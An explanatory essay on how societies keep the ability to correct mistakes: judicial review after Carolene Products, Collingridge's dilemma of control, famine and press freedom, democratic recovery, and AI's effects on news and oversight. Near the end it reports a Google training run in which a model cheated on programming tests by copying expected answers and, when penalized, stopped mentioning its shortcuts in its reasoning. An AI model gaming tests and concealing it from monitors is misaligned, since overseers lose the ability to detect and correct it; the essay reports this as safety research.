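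Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes had objected to the draft. He asked whether such laws called for a different test, or whether the difference lay in the right at stake. He wrote that a law requiring the press to be licensed directly violates a constitutional guarantee, so judges have no reason to presume it valid. Stone agreed and revised the footnote, but he replied that some restraints on political rights fall outside the specific guarantees, and he wanted judges to watch for those too. Linzer thinks that later readers have paid too much attention to process and too little to the rights themselves. For example, a poet has a right to publish even if the poems are not political and do not help anyone repeal a law.

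The milk ban also shows that an open political process does not guarantee the repeal of a bad law. Congress had still not repealed the ban in 1972, when a federal court in Illinois ruled that it no longer had a rational basis. The ban cost each shopper a few cents a can, too little to campaign over, while the dairy industry had good reason to defend it.

### Ely's theory of judicial review

The legal scholar John Hart Ely developed the footnote into a general theory in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He thought judges should intervene when people in power block the channels of political change to stay there, or when a majority's representatives disadvantage a minority out of hostility, even if that minority can vote. Judges should not search for society's fundamental values and impose them on voters. Ely compared the judge to a referee, who steps in when a team gains an unfair advantage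 but not because the wrong team has scored. Lawyers call this approach representation reinforcement.

Alabama's legislature was a good case for such a referee. In the early 1960s the state still used legislative districts based on the 1900 census, although many people had since moved to the cities. Districts with about a quarter of the population elected a majority of the state senate. Only the legislature could redraw the districts, and many of its members owed their seats to the old map. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) the Supreme Court required districts of roughly equal population, but left decisions about matters such as taxes and roads to the new legislature.

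Ely still had to explain why judges should do this work. Doerfler and Moyn (2022), in *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, argue that his real case for judges rests on comparing institutions. Ely wrote that elected politicians are "the last persons we should trust" to decide whether elections are fair, because they want to win the next one. Federal judges serve for life, so he expected them to care less about who wins.

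### Which processes matter, and who guards them?

Critics soon objected that judges cannot protect the democratic process without deciding contested moral questions. Doerfler and Moyn recount that Laurence Tribe, among others, found unspoken values behind Ely's supposedly procedural judgments. A law that penalizes a religious minority and a law that penalizes sexual harassers both burden a group that most people may dislike. A judge who objects only to the first must decide which reasons for dislike are bad. "One person's 'prejudice' is, notoriously, another's 'principle,'" the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman wrote. Voting rules raise similar questions, such as whether prisoners should vote.

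Ackerman (1985), in *Beyond Carolene Products*, also thought the footnote directed judges toward the wrong groups. Minorities must expect to lose many votes in a democracy, so losing does not show that the process is unfair. He expected poor people and victims of sex discrimination to increasingly have the stronger claim to judges' help once racial and religious minorities could take full part in politics. Strauss adds that judges are not well equipped to assess how much power each group has. Law & Liberty's *Democracy, Distrust, and the Republican Form of Government* objects that Ely assumed each group had a measurable fair share of influence, so judges could always find another shortfall to correct.

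These objections weaken the paragraph on minorities more than the one on political processes, which Ackerman said he was not challenging. A judge who stops a state from closing opposition newspapers needs some idea of what democracy requires, but doesn't have to calculate how much influence each group deserves. The harder cases are rules that might be either ordinary choices or attempts to keep opponents out.

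Doerfler and Moyn mainly object that judges may take sides. Ely considered whether judges would want to keep their own jobs, but not whether they would want their political allies to keep theirs. Doerfler and Moyn think American history has refuted his prediction, because judges have let politicians draw districts to suit themselves. In 2016, a North Carolina legislator in charge of drawing the congressional map said he wanted ten Republicans and three Democrats because he didn't think eleven to two was possible. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2019 that federal courts could not decide whether such maps were too partisan.

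Judges can also remove protections that legislators have put in place. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. In Mississippi, about 7% of eligible Black citizens were registered to vote before the act, and about 60% were in 1967. The Senate unanimously renewed the approval requirement in 2006, but in 2013 five of the nine Supreme Court justices struck down the formula used to decide which states it covered. Doerfler and Moyn would rather trust legislatures, partly because courts can obstruct popular movements that are trying to undo entrenched arrangements.

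But Alabama's city voters couldn't rely on their own legislature, because its members benefited from the disputed rules. Doerfler and Moyn could reply that Congress was free to act, as it did in 1965. That is a good answer when the members of a separate legislature don't benefit from those rules. But if the dispute is over the rules for electing Congress itself, Congress has the same conflict of interest that Alabama's legislators had.

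Judges are not always loyal to the politicians who appointed them. After the 2020 presidential election, judges from both parties, including several whom Donald Trump had appointed, rejected dozens of lawsuits that sought to overturn his defeat. But the lawsuits were weak, so the rulings are little evidence of how judges behave when the law is less clear.

Strauss replies to the critics that the footnote gives the Court an aim and a standard, and that nobody seems to have found a better approach. The footnote accounts for some of the Court's greatest successes, including electoral districts of equal population, free speech for political dissidents and the ruling against segregated schools. Dorf, in *Putting the Democracy in Democracy and Distrust*, considers Ely's book the most perceptive justification of modern constitutional law, despite the criticism. McLoughlin (2009), in *The Elysian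 Foundations of Election Law*, finds that Ely's ideas still shape thinking about election law, even if they have had little effect elsewhere.

These defenses support the rule better than they support having judges apply it. Laws that block their own repeal deserve more suspicion than ordinary laws, such as those regulating milk, but who should examine them depends on who benefits from them. A court may be the best choice in one dispute and the worst in another, so a country is safer if several bodies with different interests can challenge a restriction.

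### Collingridge's dilemma of control

A legislature can repeal a law more easily than it can undo a fleet of half-built power stations. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that any new technology poses a dilemma. Early on, people can change it cheaply but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, change has become slow and expensive.

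*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could predict what cars would do to the air or to social life. Now the harms are obvious, but so many other things depend on cars that changing cars means changing those things too. Collingridge called this process entrenchment.

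Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to improve the predictions. Collingridge thought they would fail. He followed Popper in holding that nobody can prove a decision right in advance, and he distinguished ignorance from risk. A gambler facing a risk knows the possible outcomes and their odds. Someone introducing a new technology often doesn't even know what could happen. So instead of asking which choice will turn out best, Collingridge asked which choice would be easiest to put right if it turned out badly. He had several overlapping criteria:

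- A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if its costs are small and easy to eliminate.
- A system is controllable if its managers can change its course in time and at low cost.
- A choice is flexible if it keeps other options open, for example by using many small units instead of a few large ones.
- A choice is insensitive to error if people can find and fix a mistake soon, and if choosing wrongly costs little more than choosing correctly.

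Collingridge wrote that easily corrected systems usually cost more, so following his advice means paying more now in case the decision proves wrong.

### Britain's reactors

Nuclear power was one of Collingridge's main examples of an inflexible technology, and he wrote a book about it in 1983. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists his warning signs of inflexibility: long construction times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure. Planners can check for all of these before they know how much electricity people will want.

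In 1965 the British government chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) for its second generation of nuclear stations, and the minister of power told Parliament that the country had hit the jackpot. Construction began before engineers had finished the detailed design. Agar, Goh and colleagues report that the resulting problems and delays added more than 50%, or £1 billion, to the cost. According to *Britain counts the cost of wasted energy* (Kay, 2002), planners had also greatly overestimated the growth in demand, so consumers paid for stations whose electricity they didn't need.

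Kay puts Britain's total spending on nuclear stations at more than £50 billion, including interest during construction. In 1996 the government sold a company that owned seven AGR stations and a newer reactor, Sizewell B, for £1.5 billion. The £50 billion seems to include older stations that were not part of the sale, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But Sizewell B alone had cost £3 billion, twice the company's sale price.

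Collingridge also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Planners fear blackouts more than waste, so they build for a high forecast of demand. Plentiful supply then encourages people to use more electricity, which seems to prove the forecast right. In Britain this extra use was evidently too small to match the forecast, since demand fell well short of the plans.

Even in hindsight, people disagree about how bad the AGR decision was. The economist David Henderson estimated in 1977 that it had cost Britain a net £2.1 billion compared with importing American designs. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* calls that comparison flawed and suggests that Britain's later failure to secure its energy supply was arguably a bigger error, since supporting consumers through the price spike after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cost a net £38.3 billion. A later generation may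 therefore see an earlier, cheaper mistake as useful insurance.

Nuclear power is also not inherently inflexible. According to *Why British nuclear flopped*, Britain regularly built its early stations in under five years, while Hinkley Point C will have taken at least thirteen and gone £17 billion over budget. Smaller reactors built largely in factories might be easier to stop or change, though their costs are still uncertain.

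Safety has also gone better than Collingridge's account might suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, accepts that knowledge and control tend to conflict but says that regulators have often managed the risks anyway. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and its radiation may eventually kill about 4,000 more. Pollution from American coal power killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Nuclear engineers can build in several layers of protection, and a small number of competent organizations run the plants. In many other industries, regulators can predict the harm because new machines often emit familiar pollutants. This predictability weakens Collingridge's claim about ignorance, but Britain still cannot recover the money it spent on reactors.

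### How much is it worth paying?

Suppose planners expect a country to need 5,000 extra megawatts of electricity in ten years. Large reactors would cost $5 billion, and the planners have to order them now. Small gas plants would cost $6 billion for the same capacity, but each takes only two years to build, so the planners can order them as demand grows. If the forecast is right, the reactors save $1 billion. If demand grows by only 1,000 megawatts, the country spends $1.2 billion on gas plants or $5 billion on reactors that it mostly doesn't need.

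Leaving pollution aside, Collingridge would choose the gas plants, because their worst regret is $1 billion, compared with $3.8 billion for the reactors. But if these are the only two possibilities, the reactors are cheaper on average whenever the forecast is more than about 79% likely to be right.

Croy bases his main objection on this kind of trade-off. If planners know nothing about the odds, he argues, they can't tell whether flexibility is worth what they give up for it. If they can estimate the odds, they are no longer as ignorant as Collingridge assumes. Mistakes may also be rare or trivial, and sometimes speed matters more, as in the search for an AIDS treatment. Croy would settle for a weaker rule, that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct.

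The objection is sound, but planners need less knowledge than it may suggest. They need to know only whether they can be 79% sure of a ten-year forecast, not the exact odds, and the record of British demand forecasts suggests that planners should not have been that sure. Even very rough knowledge is enough to justify a flexible option that costs only a little more. If the option costs ten times as much, planners can still use Collingridge's criteria to identify it as the flexible one, but not to show that anyone should buy it.

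### Leaded gasoline and the expert who set the limit

Leaded gasoline tests Collingridge's rule in a different way. McEvoy's doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (1979), which Collingridge supervised, reported that more than 90% of the lead in the air came from car exhaust. The researcher Robert Kehoe had concluded that lead harmed people only above 80 micrograms per 100 milliliters of blood. People in British cities typically had between 10 and 25, so they were safe by Kehoe's standard. Some newer studies suggested that lower levels harmed children, but all of them were open to dispute.

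Kehoe had also found levels of up to 15 among rural Mexicans who lived far from any industrial source of lead. He took these levels to be natural and therefore safe. The geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the natural level might be as low as 0.2, which would mean that nearly everyone was carrying far too much lead.

McEvoy left the argument open and proposed comparing ways of cutting exhaust lead by their cost for a given drop in blood lead. If one was cheap enough, the government could adopt it as insurance. Waiting for proof was dangerous because the damage to children might be irreversible by then.

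The dilemma of control explains only part of this history, because some warnings came very early. According to Kovarik's *Ethyl*, researchers at General Motors discovered the additive in December 1921, and drivers could buy it from February 1923. In October 1924 newspapers reported that workers making it had gone violently insane and died. Type Investigations (2000) reports that the makers knew of safer additives. Switching would have been relatively easy at that stage.

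The larger failure was in finding the cause and contesting the official account. Kehoe worked for the industry that made the additive, and for decades he was the leading authority on its dangers. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge's work discusses this as the "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field and set its agenda. Collingridge also blamed secrecy and unequal funding, which let one side hire more scientists than the other. A product can be fairly easy to change and still last for generations if the people who profit from it also control most of the evidence.

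### Wildavsky and learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case for learning from mistakes in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them. He thought governments relied too much on anticipation. He argued that many dangers experts predict never arrive and others come as a surprise, so money spent on a specific defense is often wasted, while wealth, knowledge and good communications help against almost any danger.

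Wildavsky also objected to demanding proof of safety before anyone may try something new. The same thing can be both dangerous and protective. A vaccine, for example, may harm a few people and save many more. If regulators forbid the trial, they prevent those few injuries, but the disease goes on killing people and nobody learns how to improve the vaccine. He still favored anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it.

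His argument works best when errors are small, visible and easy to trace. Leaded gasoline was a trial that lasted for most of a century, and for much of that time its effects on children were hard to distinguish from other causes of poor health or low test scores.

Collingridge also believed in trial and error, but while Wildavsky feared that regulators would stop people from trying useful things, Collingridge feared that people would start things they couldn't easily stop. He recommended avoiding decisions that they couldn't take in small steps. A reactor program that commits a country for forty years doesn't allow trial and error, because the country can't easily change course if the program turns out to be a mistake.

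Genus and Stirling think researchers often cite the dilemma of control while neglecting the rest of Collingridge's work, especially his suspicion of experts and his demand for open debate. They value his preference for openness, diversity and reversible steps, but point out that he never said how to identify the people a technology affects or give them real influence against powerful interests. They also see a conflict between his small steps and problems such as climate change, which may need large and rapid transformations. In their view, democracy is the most responsible way to govern innovation, so his rule for choosing technologies depends on institutions like those the footnote protects.

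### What a regulator can do without a forecast

Footnote four protects the political process through which bad laws can be corrected, while Collingridge wants technologies themselves to stay easy to change in case they prove harmful. A regulator can use both ideas without knowing what harm to expect.

Suppose a health regulator must decide whether to approve an automated system that prepares patients' medicines. Nobody knows how it might fail. The supplier wants hospitals to sign fifteen-year contracts and close their own pharmacies, and it forbids staff to discuss faults in public. The regulator might ordinarily leave prices and features to the hospitals, just as Stone left commercial laws to legislators. But the ban on discussing faults deserves much closer scrutiny, because it would hide the evidence people need to challenge the system. As in Lusky's draft, the regulator could lighten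 the burden on anyone who objects to the ban and make the supplier justify it.

Collingridge's criteria apply to the contracts and the pharmacies. The regulator could approve the system in five hospitals first, limit contracts to two years and require each hospital to keep enough pharmacists to take over. This would cost more, and the regulator would have to decide how much is reasonable, perhaps by asking what a week without any working system would do to patients.

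Either precaution alone could fail. If the regulator removes only the ban on discussing faults, nurses can report dangerous errors, but a hospital without a pharmacy has nothing to switch to. Changing only the contracts would let hospitals leave after two years, but they might never learn of the errors that would give them a reason to.

Both rules are easier to apply to a definite product or law than to a gradual change. According to the UCLA article, risks are hardest to manage when they depend on how people respond to an innovation, or when the technology is broad and vaguely defined, as AI is. A regulator may then have no single clause to strike out or purchase to delay.

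The two rules can also improve each other. Constitutional rulings are hard to correct, as the forty years of decisions against economic laws showed, so judges who protect the political process should prefer remedies that others can revise. In the Alabama case, judges imposed a temporary map for one election and left the permanent map to the legislature, which could redraw it at any time as long as the districts stayed roughly equal.

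## Historical evidence: does correction capacity matter, and can it be regained?

Under both rules, people give something up now to protect the means of correction, for instance by choosing a more expensive power station. That makes sense only if correction capacity prevents serious harm and is hard to regain once lost. The history of famine offers evidence on the first point, and countries that slid toward autocracy and later recovered offer some on the second.

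### Famine and bad news

The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He gives two reasons. Rulers don't starve in a famine, so they have little reason to act quickly unless critics and voters can hold them responsible for the deaths. They also need information, and reporters and opposition politicians expose hunger in remote districts that local officials would prefer to hide. Sen adds that famines are fairly cheap to stop, because they seldom affect more than a tenth of the population and a government can help those people buy food by offering them paid work.

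Sen lived through the Bengal famine of 1943 as a child. Two to three million people died. Indians could not vote out the British administration, which discouraged newspapers from reporting the famine. In August, Ian Stephens, the editor of *The Statesman* in Calcutta, published photographs of people dying in the streets. The famine then became a scandal in London, and official relief grew that autumn. India has had severe droughts since independence in 1947, but no famine on that scale.

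China's famine during the Great Leap Forward killed between 15 and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961. The government had moved peasants into communes and demanded enormous harvests. Local officials who reported poor harvests risked punishment, so many falsely reported good ones. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, though later statistics put it at about 200 million. The state took grain from the villages as if the harvests had been good, and it exported about four million tonnes in 1959.

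In July 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in a private letter to Mao Zedong. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against officials with similar views, which made it dangerous to report shortages as the famine worsened. The campaign was a self-entrenching harm, because it silenced the people who could have shown that it was a mistake. Mao told party officials in 1962 that without democracy "you have no understanding of what is happening down below", although by democracy he meant discussion within the party.

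But China's leaders changed course in 1961. They imported grain, took less of it from the villages and let peasants farm small private plots again, and the famine ended without elections or a free press. Suppressed reports were only part of the cause. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in 2015 that death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person. They attribute this to a procurement system that took more from productive regions and could not adjust when a harvest failed. Honest officials working with slow statistics might have made some of the same mistakes.

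India and China differed in much more than their newspapers, so comparing them leaves open many other explanations. Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, avoided some of this problem by comparing states within India. They followed 16 large states from 1958 to 1992 and examined how each government responded when food production fell or floods damaged crops. In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% rise in government food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile, the rise was 2.28%. Governments also responded more strongly where elections held them more accountable.

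Newspapers in local languages accounted for most of the effect, which fits Sen's argument, because a local paper is more likely to cover a failed harvest nearby. However, states with many newspaper readers may also have better-organized farmers who would have demanded relief anyway. Besley and Burgess measured what governments distributed and spent, not how many lives this saved.

### Hunger in democracies

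Democracies have been much less successful against chronic hunger. Sen himself made this point with the economist Jean Drèze in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989). India's death rate in the mid-1980s was about 12 per thousand people a year, compared with 7 in China. In a population of 781 million, the difference came to 3.9 million deaths a year. Over eight years, that roughly equals many estimates of the total death toll of the Great Leap famine. In India's 2019–21 national health survey, more than a third of children under five were still too short for their age, a common sign of poor nutrition.

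India had a free press and competitive elections for nearly all of this time. A famine kills many people at once in one place, so journalists can photograph it and ask a minister to explain. But a malnourished child's death from diarrhea is rarely news, and the parents may blame bad luck. China lowered its death rate with basic health care and vaccination, which its rulers chose with little pressure from voters or the press. Correction capacity therefore helps most with sudden harms that have an obvious remedy, and some governments do well on other problems without it.

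Critics also dispute whether democracies prevent famines. As evidence that they do, Sen and others cite Maharashtra, where Indian authorities employed millions of people on public works during a drought in the early 1970s. Yet some later estimates put excess deaths there at around 130,000. In Malawi, which had held multiparty elections since 1994, hunger killed between several hundred and a few thousand people in 2002. The government had sold most of the country's grain reserve and was slow to act on warnings from churches and aid groups. During Niger's food crisis in 2005, the elected president told the BBC that his people looked well fed.

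Sudan is a harder case for Sen. It had an elected government and a lively press from 1986 to 1989, but in 1988 a famine in the south killed perhaps 250,000 people. The south was at war, and many southern constituencies had not voted in 1986. Most Irish people also had no vote during the famine of the 1840s, which killed about a million people even though British newspapers covered it widely and Ireland had seats in Parliament.

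A defender of Sen can fairly say that neither country was fully democratic, but if every famine counts as proof that a country was not really a democracy, Sen's claim becomes true by definition. A weaker claim fits the cases better, which is that governments usually prevent mass starvation among people who can publicize it and help vote the government out. Those who are starving need this power themselves, since a free press in the capital did not save the people of southern Sudan.

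### How often do countries turn back?

Researchers have studied how often countries regain democracy, but they have not directly measured how often societies regain correction capacity. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate political institutions around the world. Its electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, freedom of speech, sources of information and freedom of association. These matter a great deal for noticing, contesting and deciding, but less for finding causes or carrying out a change.

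Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, used the index to find what they later called U-turns, in which a country becomes less democratic and then recovers. A decline counts if the score falls by at least 0.01 in the first year and by at least 0.10 in total. The score must then rise by at least 0.10, starting within five years of the end of the decline. If the final score is within 0.10 of the original, they consider the old level restored.

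They found 98 such episodes between 1900 and 2022, or 48% of completed declines. The share was 42% before 1994 and almost 70% afterward. Another 40 declines were still under way, and if none of those turns around, the overall share falls to 40%. The version published in 2025 reports 102 U-turns, which make up 52% of declines since 1900 and 73% of those in the last thirty years.

Countries regained or exceeded their old level in 93% of the U-turns in the earlier version and 90% in the published one. These percentages exclude declines that were not reversed. Of all 204 finished declines in the earlier version, about 45% ended with the country at or above its old level.

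A restored country is also not necessarily a democracy. More than half of the 98 episodes began in an autocracy, and 48 ended in one. Argentina's score fell from 0.40 in 1950 to 0.14 in 1956, then reached 0.48 by 1960. This counts as a full recovery, although the Peronists, the biggest party, were barred from the 1958 election. Countries that began as democracies did better. Democracy broke down in 39 of those 44 cases and returned in almost all of them.

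In another way the study is too pessimistic, because the five-year limit leaves out slow recoveries. Argentina's last military dictatorship took power in 1976 and gave way to an elected government in 1983. This is not a U-turn by the study's definition, because six years separated the decline from the recovery.

On average, a decline that countries later reversed lasted 2.9 years, improvement began 2.4 years after that, and recovery took 3.7 years. Nord and colleagues suggest that the type of damage affects recovery. After a short coup, a country can reopen its parliament and courts with much of their staff and knowledge intact. Rebuilding takes longer when a government has gradually dismantled institutions or turned them to its own purposes.

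V-Dem's *U-turns*, a policy brief from January 2025, reports that no democracy had regained its former level after breaking down in a decline that lasted more than ten years, except possibly Bolivia. Long declines may destroy the capacity to recover, as in the model where damage erodes capacity. Alternatively, courts and opposition parties may already have been weak in those countries, which would explain both why the decline lasted so long and why nobody reversed it.

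### Do the recoveries last?

In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) count a country's return to democracy as an enduring recovery if the index falls by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. By this test, about 82% of recoveries before 1994 endured, but only two of the 21 since then did. Those two, Mali and Malawi, had both stopped counting as democracies by the sixth year.

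Their figures are less reliable than they look. They report the recent success rate as 10.5%, which does not quite match two out of 21 (9.5%). Five of the 21 recoveries also ended in 2022, the last year of data, so it was too early to know whether they would last. Leaving those out gives two out of 16, or 12.5%. The test is also strict. A country fails it if its score falls by 0.06, a drop that Nord and colleagues would consider too small to count as a new decline.

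Yet Malawi's judges and voters corrected the flawed 2019 election, so a country can fix a very serious mistake even when its democracy is weak by V-Dem's measure.

The two studies are compatible, since countries may usually return to their earlier level of democracy but often fail to stay there. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, take a stricter view of recovery. Of the 25 countries they count where elected governments have eroded democracy since 1990, only four have regained their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. Yet Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka to show how a recovery fails. Voters there removed President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015, but his supporters still filled many institutions, his successor tried to make him prime minister in 2018, and his brother won the presidency in 2019. Since experts disagree about whether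 Sri Lanka has recovered, they are unlikely to agree on how often countries recover.

Bianchi and colleagues' explanations are more useful than their percentage. Officials appointed by the old government can block reform, as Poland's Constitutional Tribunal did after the government changed in 2023. The new government can either tolerate years of obstruction or break the rules to remove these officials, which weakens respect for the law. It may also find its predecessor's powers convenient. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency in 2021 after his predecessor had jailed him on false charges. His government decriminalized criticism of the president but later stopped opposition parties from organizing.

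### Hungary after Orbán

Hungary tests the ten-year pattern. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, came to power in 2010 and gradually weakened the courts, the press and elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies the country as an electoral autocracy since 2018, meaning it held multiparty elections but fell short of democracy. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, defeated Fidesz and won enough seats to amend the constitution. People could therefore still notice the government's failures, campaign against it and vote it out, though all of this had become harder.

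Carrying out the change has been harder. In June, *Operation Fegefeuer* (Tschinderle, 2026) reported that many of Orbán's appointees were still in place. By then, parliament had retroactively limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which in practice prevents Orbán's return to the job, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). By the end of November, the government had also removed the president and forced out the head of the Constitutional Court, according to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026). *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) describes an energetic effort to rebuild democracy, with occasional stumbles. But a narrower victory would not have let Magyar change the constitution. And a government that can remove a president and a chief judge within months faces few checks itself.

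### A matter of degree

Hungarian voters removed a government that had spent sixteen years entrenching itself, and Argentina returned to democracy after a dictatorship too long to count as a U-turn. These cases suggest that self-entrenchment is a matter of degree. If people have a 20% chance each year of reversing a harm, they have an 89% chance of reversing it within ten years. If the harm weakens the press and the courts enough to cut the yearly chance to 5%, the ten-year chance falls to 40%. That harm might seem permanent to the people living with it, but a historian looking back over a century would probably find that people had reversed it.

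The evidence does not show where on this scale a new harm belongs, partly because of selection. Countries that recover may have suffered milder damage or had stronger courts and parties from the start, so their success is weak evidence of what others could achieve. Autocracies may also be less durable than they appear. Chong and Gradstein's *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, a study of 202 countries from 1900 to 2024, found that their advantage in durability largely disappears after accounting for historical composition.

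The sample is also small. If each recent recovery had a 30% chance of enduring, two or fewer of the 16 would still endure about one time in ten. Even that calculation treats the countries as independent, although they shared the same wars, financial crises and foreign donors.

V-Dem's scores also depend on expert judgment, and they measure democracy rather than correction capacity. A country might regain free elections while its auditors and accident investigators remain weak, and the index would barely reflect that weakness. The famine evidence does concern failures to correct a mistake, but mostly one type of mistake that is unusually visible.

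### Complacency

Repeated recovery can make a democracy complacent. In *The Confidence Trap* (2013), the political theorist David Runciman examines seven crises between 1918 and 2008, including the Depression, the Cuban missile crisis and the financial crash. He argues that democracies are bad at seeing a crisis coming but good at getting out of one, because they keep trying new things until something works. In his account, citizens learn that the system will cope, so they put off dealing with problems such as debt and climate change, and each success makes the next crisis more likely.

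Runciman's cases come mainly from established Western democracies that survived, so they cannot show how often complacency destroys a democracy. His argument also implies that a good record of recovery becomes less reliable if people neglect their courts and newspapers because of it, even if it was accurate when they first consulted it.

Some countries have acted before a crisis. In 2024 Germany wrote the structure of its Constitutional Court into the constitution, including its sixteen seats and twelve-year terms, so a simple majority in parliament can no longer change it. Norway has strengthened the independence of its judges and election workers. Bianchi and colleagues find that few other democracies have systematically reviewed their legal foundations.

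## How AI affects each step of correction

In most of the historical cases, governments damaged correction capacity because they wanted to escape scrutiny. AI can also damage it unintentionally, for instance by keeping readers away from the websites whose income pays for reporters. But AI helps people find and fix mistakes too, and there is evidence of both harm and benefit at most of the five steps.

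### Noticing: the news business

Google's AI Overviews are generated answers that appear above the ordinary search results and list the web pages they draw on. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites figures showing that they appeared on 43% of American searches by mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier. Many people read the answer and never visit those pages.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured this loss of visits. Early in 2026 they recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension that removed the overviews for a randomly chosen group, and tracked everyone's searches for two weeks. In an article on ProMarket, a website about competition policy, they report that an overview cut clicks to outside websites by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without a click by 34.5%. The overviews did not make people more satisfied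 with their searches. Liu cites a second randomized experiment with a similar result.

If overviews appear on 43% of searches and remove 40% of the clicks there, websites lose about 17% of all clicks from Google. This assumes those searches would otherwise have produced as many clicks as the rest, which may not be true. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) finds a smaller loss for English Wikipedia, about 5% of its search traffic, by comparing its articles with the same articles in German and French during Google's staggered rollout. The links inside the overviews replace few of the lost visits. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people click on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to a results page with an overview.

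News publishers have lost many readers, though AI is only one cause. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows that visits to top American news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The comparison exaggerates the decline because a presidential election took place in November 2024. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. But Google launched AI Overviews in the United States only in May 2024, so they cannot explain the first two years of that fall. In a trade survey cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the median premium publisher got 10% fewer visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier.

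Income has held up better than traffic. Tobitt (2026), in *'First tremors' of AI earthquake showing in digital revenue hit*, reports that the digital revenue of 13 British publishers fell by 4.55% in the first quarter of 2026, after four quarters of growth. Revenue still grew at 62% of the publishers, so a few must have taken most of the losses. Recruitment advertising, which has little to do with how many people read the news, had one of the steepest declines.

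Fewer visits to news sites make errors harder to notice only if newsrooms lose reporters who would have uncovered them. There is some evidence that such losses matter. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that after a local newspaper closed, violations at American companies' facilities in the area rose by 1.1% and penalties rose by 15%. Those newspapers closed for reasons other than AI Overviews, so the link between AI Overviews and more misconduct is an inference.

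A publisher can't easily escape the problem alone. In June 2026 Britain's competition authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI answers without a penalty in ordinary search, and by the end of August every website in the world had this option. Liu looked at 14,871 sites that had the clearest reason to leave, because they had already blocked AI companies from collecting their text. A week later, more than 99.5% of them still appeared as sources in AI Overviews, and Liu found no sign that many had left by mid-November. Liu thinks this is probably because an overview still brings a site some visitors, while a site that leaves gives its place to a competitor. Each publisher may therefore do best by staying, even if they would all earn more by leaving together.

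AI search can also bring readers to the news. In autumn 2024, the Washington Post showed 10,922 of 37,561 readers an AI answer above the ordinary results when they searched its website. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that AI search spread readers' collective attention more widely and gave them more information in common. However, the answers cited the Post's own articles, so the newspaper kept the visits it would lose if Google answered the question.

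### Noticing: mistakes by AI and by mathematicians

People also need to notice what AI systems do wrong. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts, such as passing a programming test by copying the expected answers into the code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

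Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for example from 100 to 126, the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

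Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working, but Google's researchers could also inspect the solutions and found that it was not. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Even without such a penalty, a different problem may remain. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because no test for it existed yet.

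AI agents have found mistakes that people had missed for decades. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians proved the list complete, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in 24 days in a language that lets a computer check every step.

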